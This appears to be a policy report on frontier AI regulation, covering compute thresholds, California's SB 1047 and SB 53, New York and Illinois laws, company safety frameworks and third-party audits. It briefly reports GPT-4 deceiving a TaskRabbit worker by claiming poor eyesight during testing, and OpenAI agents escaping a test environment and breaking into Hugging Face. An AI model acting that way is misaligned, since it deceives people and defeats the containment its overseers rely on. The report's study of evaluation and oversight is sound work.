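A cluster at the order's limit performs 10^20 operations per second, so at full speed it would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, the run would take 29 days. The cluster limit was very high for its time. Reaching it would take about 320,000 Nvidia A100s, a standard AI processor of the early 2020s, at the 312 trillion operations per second per chip that Heim and Koessler use in their example.

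People often confuse total operations with operations per second. ABC News described the reporting threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, a speed that would require a million clusters of the size the order specified.

### Which operations count

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, which is called pre-training. They then improve it by fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards good results. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training. They argued that the scaling laws described pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that counting later training would require developers to recount and report again whenever somebody adjusted a model.

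A recital to the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. SB 53 likewise counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run.

The broader count, which includes compute used after pre-training, has held up better. Heim and Koessler wrote in the spring of 2024, just before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth five to twenty times as much compute. A law that counted only pre-training would now leave out much of what makes a model good at writing code or finding software flaws. It would also have the kind of gap that Anderljung and colleagues worried about, since a developer could stop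 pre-training below the threshold and keep improving the model by other means. The practical objection to the broader count still stands, because a company that updates a model every few weeks has to keep a running total.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but concede much to their critics. In their account, compute predicts loss, loss predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict risk. Each prediction is imprecise, and the last is the least precise because the harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They therefore conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk".

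Training compute remains in use as a threshold for practical reasons. It is easy to calculate and known before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Cheating is also hard to benefit from. A company can tune a model to score badly on a benchmark, but if it cuts compute while using the same methods, it gets a worse model.

So they recommend using compute as an initial filter. A company whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the government and examine the model closely, and tests of its capabilities would then determine which safeguards it needs. They accept precautions during training if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create. A platform that large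 is worth examining, though it may not be harmful.

The order fitted this advice closely, since it asked companies for information and did not restrict their models. The EU Act mostly fits as well. A company whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but the company may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

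In June 2024, a month after Heim and Koessler's paper came out, the Assembly privacy committee moved SB 1047 away from the paper's advice by removing the limited duty exemption. The exemption had served as a rough second test for models that crossed the compute threshold. Without it, the bill relied more on compute to decide which models to regulate than Heim and Koessler thought it should.

SB 53 requires large developers above the compute threshold to publish a safety framework. In that framework, the developers set their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk.

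Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, thinks it is a mistake to use compute even as a first filter. In a July 2024 paper she found "no clear scientific support" for treating compute as a proxy for risk and called existing thresholds "shortsighted". Hooker had helped write the proposal herself, as a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misdescribed laws that used thresholds mainly to decide who deserved scrutiny. They were largely right about the laws of early 2024, but her prediction that the thresholds would soon be obsolete has held up better than her description of those laws.

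### Tests of cost and revenue

| Text | Threshold | Additional test | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | None, but the Commission can add models below the line | European Commission |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training compute costing over $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
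| SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | The Legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

Wiener added the $100 million cost test to SB 1047 to reassure startups. The figure is close to the estimate in the 2023 footnote, but it is also a round number near the market price, so the match is weak evidence that the figure came from the footnote. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental.

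SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds would soon have diverged. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost about $30 million by the end of 2026, and a model would need more than 3 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027, but it had no power over the cost threshold, which would have risen with inflation, so it could not have stopped the bill's coverage from shrinking every year.

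In SB 53, Wiener replaced the threshold based on a model's training cost with one based on the company's revenue. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has some duties, such as publishing basic safety information when it releases the model. Only a developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year has to publish a safety framework. The revenue threshold spares startups more reliably, and a company can't avoid it by training more cheaply. But a company can develop advanced models without having any revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling anything. If it trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have only the lighter duties, however capable the model was.

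### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided the best evidence so far against the existing compute thresholds. His scaling laws had earlier made compute look like a sensible thing to regulate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. "In many cases they used considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). backslashN, a LessWrong user, added that Anthropic had confirmed on social media that the figure included reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. Counting that work therefore does not bring these models up to 10^26.

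The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who often comments on compute, replied on LessWrong that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. He added that several of its mid-sized Opus models were probably below it.

If the executive order had survived, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without reporting their training to the government, although it might still have had to report its computing clusters. SB 1047 wouldn't have covered those models either, since a model had to meet both of its tests.

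SB 53 matters most here because it is in force and Anthropic is a Californian company. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic remains a large frontier developer and must publish a framework. But the framework only has to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic only has to publish safety information at release for those models. For a Claude model below that threshold, however capable, publishing this information is voluntary. A rival with $10 billion in revenue would have no duties under the law if it kept all its models just below the threshold.

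The EU Act has the best approach because it still presumes that any model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it lets the Commission designate models below that range. The 10^25 threshold looked too strict when European negotiators chose it in 2023, but after three years of better algorithms it looks about right.

The disclosure also weakens one of the practical arguments for using compute as a threshold. Heim and Koessler listed outside verification as an advantage, but they meant checks by the cloud companies that supply the chips. SB 53 and the EU Act rely first on developers' own counts, and outside estimates can be far off. Nesov had guessed that the fourth generation of Opus began with 3 × 10^26 operations, and he lowered his estimate after the announcement.

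### Lowering the line, or replacing it

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that set it at 10^25. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed in a statement that Anthropic had turned its policy proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic presumably knew by then that a 10^26 threshold would miss most of its own models.

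David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the lower figure. In October he warned that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he said that 10^25 was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison, at least for Anthropic.

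Sacks's worry about startups is harder to dismiss. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost $7 million in 2024. At the rate of decline they cite, the cost would now be about $3 million, which many startups can afford. Small companies can reach 10^25 because of the same efficiency that lets a leading company stay under 10^26. A threshold low enough to cover the best models will therefore cover many ordinary ones within a year or two.

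A threshold that falls by formula, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, runs into the same problem faster. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. A threshold set at 10^26 in October 2023 would have had to fall to about 4 × 10^24 by October 2026 to catch equally capable models. Lowering it would make sense if those models were still dangerous. But companies would have been selling such models for years by then, and if nothing terrible had happened, the case for regulating them would be weak. This is why Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise a threshold as well as to lower it. The reasons to raise it include better evidence that a class of models is harmless and a growing number of small developers who can afford to cross it.

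"Effective compute" adjusts the raw compute count for better algorithms. It tracks capability more closely, but to calculate it a regulator needs to know how much compute each company's unpublished methods save. Using pretraining loss would avoid that step, because loss measures the result directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One clear problem for a statute is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

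Another approach is to apply thresholds to companies instead of models. The policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, with research and development spending as one possible trigger. The FRONTIER Act in Congress similarly uses thresholds for revenue and AI spending. This report has no evidence linking the paper to the bill beyond their similarity and dates. Anthropic's disclosure makes no difference to such a test. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the bill's lower tier starts at $1 billion over three years.

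Unlike a compute threshold, a company test doesn't apply to a particular model, so an agency can't use it to choose which of a company's thirty models to examine. It also misses a small group that builds something dangerous cheaply.

California will soon have to decide which companies its AI rules should cover, because the Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, lists this among the first choices the state faces. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Read literally, that recommendation would remove the need for a threshold and bring the pizza chain's chatbot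 back under the rules.

There is still a decent case for keeping compute in the law. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told ABC News in 2024 that compute was "sort of the best thing we have" for judging which models might be dangerous. That is less true now that capability tests are better, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Some duties, such as guarding a model against theft, have to begin during training. The largest models probably still exceed 10^26 operations. Nesov points out that even if new methods made training three times as efficient, a developer might still need about that many to match Fable 5.

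The most robust arrangement is probably the European one with a company test added. An agency would watch developers whose spending or revenue exceeded a set level. Those developers would know in advance to examine any model above a low compute threshold, and the agency could add models that fell below it. Startups would lose little, since the company test would exempt most of them whatever they trained. The agency would need staff who could recognise a dangerous model without relying on its size, but the August amendments to SB 1047 removed the bill's specialist regulator.

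## Safety frameworks: from company policy to statute

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires have a clearer history than its 10^26 figure, and they began as promises to stop.

### Agreeing the consequences before the test

In 2023 ARC Evals, now called METR, was a small team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley. It had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could copy themselves and acquire money and computing power, and found that neither could. But nobody had settled what a company should do if a later model could.

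ARC Evals proposed what it called a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a developer names a capability that would be dangerous with its present safeguards, such as guiding someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a pathogen. It designs tests for that capability and sets the threshold low enough to give some warning, because a model can improve between rounds of testing. It also specifies the safeguards it will need once a model reaches that threshold, for instance better protection against theft of the weights. The developer commits to keeping the model off the market or suspending training, depending on the danger, if those safeguards aren't ready by then.

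The developer decides all this early because it will be a poor judge later. A company that has just spent heavily on a model, with a rival about to release one, can usually find reasons to dismiss a worrying test result.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a level for which the safeguards weren't ready. It thanked the nonprofit ARC Evals for helping to develop these commitments. ARC Evals published its own explanation of the idea a week after the policy came out.

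People on AI safety forums began arguing about the policies within weeks. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called them "pauses done right", because a company would stop for a stated reason and know what would let it resume. Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote that they were no substitute for regulation but made good regulation more likely. Siméon Campos, who ran a French AI safety organisation, called them "risk management done wrong". He argued that a firm in an older industry first states how much risk is tolerable and then shows that its product stays below that level. Anthropic had named dangerous capabilities without saying what chance of disaster it would accept.

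In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. Amazon, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu all signed, so the promise to halt had spread well beyond the people who worried most about AI. Nobody could enforce the commitments, and the companies would set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate".

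The frameworks that followed varied a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine recurring features, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, and conditions for halting release or development. It also notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasised risks in particular fields of use more than catastrophic risks, while xAI and the coding company Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores.

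### SB 1047's outside limit

SB 1047's version of the framework, the safety and security protocol, came with a limit that the company policies lacked. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a developer could not use or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. This limit would have applied whatever the protocol allowed, so a company that fully complied with a weak protocol could still have broken the law. In a dispute, a judge would have decided whether a risk was unreasonable.

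### The Working Group and SB 53

Fei-Fei Li led the Joint California Policy Working Group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), bases its principles on "trust but verify". One of its historical cases is the tobacco industry, which knew far more than the public about the harm its products did. The group concluded from such cases that companies should disclose more about safety and that outsiders should be able to check it. It did not recommend a ban on releasing dangerous models.

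When the Working Group's report came out, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Three weeks later, on 9 July 2025, Wiener added the framework duty and credited the group in his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Nearly every step from ARC Evals to the statute is therefore documented, although the Legislature credited the companies and did not mention ARC Evals.

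The July version required developers to describe their tests and safeguards but not to name the capabilities that would trigger the safeguards, even though naming those capabilities was the central part of the 2023 idea. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added capability thresholds that month, as one of several amendments it drew from the Working Group's report.

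The July text also required a developer to describe its plans "in specific detail" and, if it released a model that would pose a catastrophic risk, to publish its reasons. Both requirements had gone by September. The final law is vaguer about what a framework must contain, requiring a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics. But it also requires the developer to "comply with" its framework, whereas the July text required a developer only to "write, implement" and publish one.

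Most of the ten topics match a feature on METR's list, such as thresholds, safeguards, security of weights, internal governance and updates. Nothing in SB 53 matches METR's conditions for halting. The closest topic is how the developer reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer could meet that requirement by describing a review that never blocks deployment or internal use.

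A company may still promise in its framework to halt, and SB 53 then obliges it to keep that promise. But the maximum fine is small, at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million, one of many changes that the Assembly privacy committee attributed to "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

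### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators had gone further. The RAISE Act, as they passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. The amendments, passed in 2026 as S.8828, removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the act with language close to California's.

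Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the policy scholar Joseph Dunne thinks the three laws look like an "intentionally coordinated set". The shared template supports this view, though Illinois legislators could have copied it without consulting anyone. Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028 according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

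| Text | If a model is too dangerous | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Pause training or withhold the model until safeguards are ready | The company |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Do not develop or release it | The company, with advice from governments |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Do not use or release it | A court, applying "unreasonable risk" |
| SB 53, 2025 | Follow the published framework | The company |
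| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Do not release it | A court, applying "unreasonable risk" |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Follow the published framework | The company |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Follow the published framework | The company; an auditor checks compliance |

Governor Newsom of California vetoed the first bill that would have let a court overrule a company's judgement of its own model, and Governor Hochul of New York had that power removed from the second. CSIS sees an "emerging consensus" on publishing safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. That consensus covers only disclosure, and the states still let developers decide how safe a model has to be.

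All three state laws also let a developer meet certain duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

### For and against a duty to disclose

John Bailey, comparing the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A statute written in 2023 might have prescribed tests for whether a chatbot gives bad advice. By 2026 developers had to worry about agents that broke out of test environments, and the legislature would have had to amend the statute to cover them. Under SB 53, by contrast, developers revise their own frameworks at least once a year.

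Disclosure also makes a promise legally enforceable. California can now fine a large developer that ignores its framework, whereas the Seoul signatories risked only embarrassment if they broke their commitments. Anthropic gave another reason for backing the law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), praising the flexibility it leaves developers in how they carry out their safety measures.

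Critics object to that flexibility because, if the law punishes a company only for breaking its own promises, the company's lawyers will advise it to promise little. The Assembly committee's staff had noted that the bill set no "particular standards" for frameworks and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. Read literally, that wording allows a company to answer that it does not manage them.

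Companies' frameworks were vague even before the law gave them a reason to be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and found that their frameworks worked better as internal tools than for holding anyone accountable, because they used so much discretionary language and deferred so many details. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* compares the frameworks with nuclear safety. It praises Anthropic for looking for early signs of dangerous abilities, since no test can reveal everything a model can do, but concludes that in several places the frameworks miss even the basic standards of a mature industry.

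Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, and so relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group, which lobbies for AI regulation, wants Congress to define an adequate framework and hold every covered developer to that minimum. This would close the gap only if someone can define what is adequate. Representative Lofgren's worry that the science is immature applies more strongly to a federal minimum than to a plan each company writes for itself.

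I find the critics more convincing on one point. A legislature that can't yet specify the right tests could still require a developer to state what result would make it stop. That takes no advanced science, and sixteen companies had already agreed to something similar in Seoul.

### The first year under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. By then, Anthropic had published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its responsible scaling policy. In February, it rewrote the scaling policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally whenever safeguards fell behind. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors continued.

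The company that had made the first promise to halt withdrew it within two months of California's SB 53 taking effect. The law could not have prevented this even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, because a developer may change its framework as it likes, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Kaplan's reason is also serious, since a pause by one careful company may hand the lead to a less careful one. Only a rule that binds all the leading developers would solve that problem, and none of the three state laws contains one.

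A dispute over OpenAI's framework tests the other half of the argument, that a broken promise becomes punishable. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can argue about what they meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also work on its own for long periods.

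The second dispute, which is harder for OpenAI to explain, concerns the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May. Under the framework, OpenAI would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations this year. OpenAI says that it is "confident" it complies and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

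SB 53 requires a large developer, when it reports on a new frontier model, to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers, it should have published a summary of them; if it didn't assign them, it failed to follow its own framework. Its best defence is that its tests under the Preparedness Framework are equivalent, which may be true for hacking and weapons. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four risks in the newer document. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

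OpenAI's legal document covers a danger that its main safety policy leaves out, which doesn't fit the prediction that companies will promise as little as possible. The document's four risks are the same four that the EU's Code of Practice singles out, and both use risk tiers. OpenAI probably wrote one document for both California and the EU. If so, SB 53 may allow California to enforce a promise that OpenAI wrote largely for the EU.

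The Preparedness Framework also shows how much OpenAI still decides for itself. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level, and released the model. In the framework's first edition, in December 2023, OpenAI said it would develop a model further only if safeguards brought its risk down to "high" or below. Releasing Astra doesn't necessarily contradict that, because the new rating describes an ability, which safeguards may make less dangerous. But SB 53 gives nobody outside OpenAI the authority to decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

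The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published a promise and the reports to compare it with. That is an argument for disclosure, but it also supports Americans for Responsible Innovation's warning that enforcement would depend on outsiders noticing problems. The Attorney General did sue OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), he accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public through inadequate safeguards, a much broader charge than a missing risk tier.

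Ziosi and colleagues, in Carnegie's review of the law's first year, defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. But they still list "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the choices California has to make, which concedes much of the objection. The reviewers are also sympathetic to the law's approach. Cuéllar, one of the reviewers, co-led the Working Group that devised it and has since joined Anthropic.

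In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended baseline standards that would take California further from the disclosure model. The governor said "the state, not companies themselves" should set the standards, and independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it applied strict standards to large models regardless of how they were used. If the Legislature adopts the new recommendations, state officials will have to say how much risk is too much, a question Campos accused Anthropic of skipping in 2023.

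## Third-party evaluation and audit

The Midas Project had to compare OpenAI's published documents to work out whether the company had assigned the risk tiers that its framework promised. An auditor with access to internal records could probably have found out in an afternoon. Judging whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards are good enough is much harder, because an outsider would need skilled hackers, access to the model and weeks of testing.

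An audit checks whether a developer did what its safety framework or the law requires, while an evaluation tests what a model can do. Bills tend to call both third-party review. AI safety researchers developed many of the relevant evaluations, but auditing is much older than AI. Some recent bills would also have government-licensed private bodies judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

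### Testing for dangerous abilities

ARC Evals tested early versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, by connecting them to a program that let the model run code and work through a plan. The model couldn't raise money or copy itself, but in one exercise it persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. It told the worker that it had poor eyesight. The testers never had the final version, and they couldn't fine-tune the model to bring out abilities they might have missed. OpenAI had no obligation to give them any access.

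Two months later, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general proposal in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted developers to test whether a model had dangerous abilities, such as hacking, deception or spreading copies of itself, and separately whether it was inclined to use them. They advised treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or its own goals were bad. Developers would use the results in decisions about further training, release and security. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center was a co-author, and the paper discusses the center's tests.

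Shevlane and colleagues also wanted outsiders to test models, because a developer can be too invested in its own product to look hard for problems. They called this "external model audit", although the auditors would mostly run evaluations. The loose use of "audit" in later bills therefore comes partly from the researchers themselves.

The paper's influence on the law is less certain. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would help test their models for security risks. In October, the executive order required developers to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers play the attacker. The paper had proposed the same idea a few months earlier, but the timing alone doesn't prove influence, and red-teaming was already used in military exercises and computer security.

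California's SB 53 has a weak provision on outside testing, because it requires large developers to disclose their use of third parties but doesn't require them to allow outside testing. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a model, the developer must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could probably comply by saying so. The Joint California Policy Working Group had recommended outside assessment, along with legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

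### Auditing before AI safety

Since the 1930s, American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish accounts checked by outside accountants, whom the companies choose and pay. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect audit firms and restricting the consulting work they could do for companies they audited, but it left companies paying for their own audits.

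Researchers who study discrimination have been auditing software for years. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed people's sex from photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but no more than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the products themselves and didn't need the companies' cooperation. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues later compared AI auditing with auditing in finance and other industries, and argued that outside auditors need legal access and a body to oversee them.

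In 2023, New York City began requiring employers that used hiring software to publish the results of an independent audit for bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers had considerable discretion over whether the law covered their software, so a missing audit didn't prove a violation.

The federal bills on frontier models borrow from accounting. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, requires verifiers to report any "material weakness", an accountants' term for a serious flaw in a company's controls. A "lead assessment partner" signs the report, much as an audit partner at an accounting firm would. The form of the audit comes from older law, and AI safety contributed its subject, a company's plan for catastrophic risk.

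### The audit clause from Sacramento to Washington

As of March 2024, SB 1047 asked developers to conduct audits only "as appropriate" while following their safety protocols. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the proposed Frontier Model Division would have accredited third parties to certify that developers followed its standards, but developers would not have had to hire one.

The final bill was much stricter. It would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year from 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the developer met the bill's safety duties, including reasonable care, and not just whether it followed a plan it had written itself. Newsom vetoed the bill.

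SB 53, as Newsom signed it, did not revive the audit duty. Some accounts still describe a version from the summer of 2025, which would have required yearly audits from 2030. The signed law kept the disclosures about outside testing but dropped the compliance audit, although the audit is the easier of the two to carry out.

Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315, under which audits begin in 2028. New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill under which a "third party verifier" hired by the developer would check whether the developer follows its own framework.

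Illinois's SB 315 probably influenced the federal clause. *A View from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that the Great American AI Act builds on that bill's main distinguishing feature. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as raising "leading state-level" rules on auditing to a national standard, which documents a link with the states but not with any particular bill.

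Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor must assess a developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, used the same phrase in its audit clause. Congressional staff may have copied it from SB 1047 or from a later state bill that had already copied it.

### Licensed private verifiers

In 2019 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, published *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They thought governments would struggle to write technical rules for AI quickly enough, and that companies left alone would write rules to suit themselves. Under their plan, a government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which, so the regulators would compete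 to find better and cheaper methods. A regulator that failed to deliver the outcome would lose its licence.

Clark and Hadfield saw that private regulators might compete by being lenient with their customers. Their solution was a government able to measure results and willing to withdraw licences. Hadfield had already argued for licensed private regulators in a 2016 book that wasn't mainly about AI. The idea therefore came from law and economics, and the 2019 paper applied it to AI safety. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a regulator would oversee.

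In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, proposed SB 813, under which the Attorney General would have licensed private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, but a developer that earned it would have gained a defence in court if its model injured somebody or damaged property. Opponents objected to letting private bodies grant protection from lawsuits, and the bill did not pass that year. In spring 2025 Dean Ball made a similar proposal, in which developers would accept private oversight in exchange for legal protection.

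SB 813 closely matches the 2019 design, in which private regulators hold licences and can lose them. Without a statement from the bill's drafters, the match shows only that the same idea existed earlier. The link between SB 813 and the federal bills is better documented. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813 and then promoted "independent verification organisations", the name used in the federal bills. When the FRONTIER Act came out, Fathom said it had "developed and championed the independent verification model for AI". Fathom has an interest in claiming credit, and the basic model is older than its campaign, but it clearly helped spread the idea and works with legislators across the country.

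SB 813 offered legal protection to developers who chose to hire a verifier. The federal bills would require developers to hire one whether or not they wanted legal protection. The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would both shield the verifier from lawsuits.

### The June draft and the July bill

According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June 2026 discussion draft of the Act would have required large developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the director of CAISI, the AI testing body in the Commerce Department. Twice a year, the same verifier would have checked both whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The director could also have asked for extra audits. Verifiers would have reported to the director and could have referred violations for enforcement.

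Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act separated compliance audits from verification. The sponsors had revised the text after comments, partly to "sharpen" the auditing rules, according to a press release republished by Capitol Releases. Under the new text, large developers need a yearly compliance audit, and only very large ones also need a licensed verifier.

| | Yearly compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed verifier |
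|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The developer, from the licensed bodies |
| Who pays | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The developer hires the verifier; regulations would set the rules on funding |
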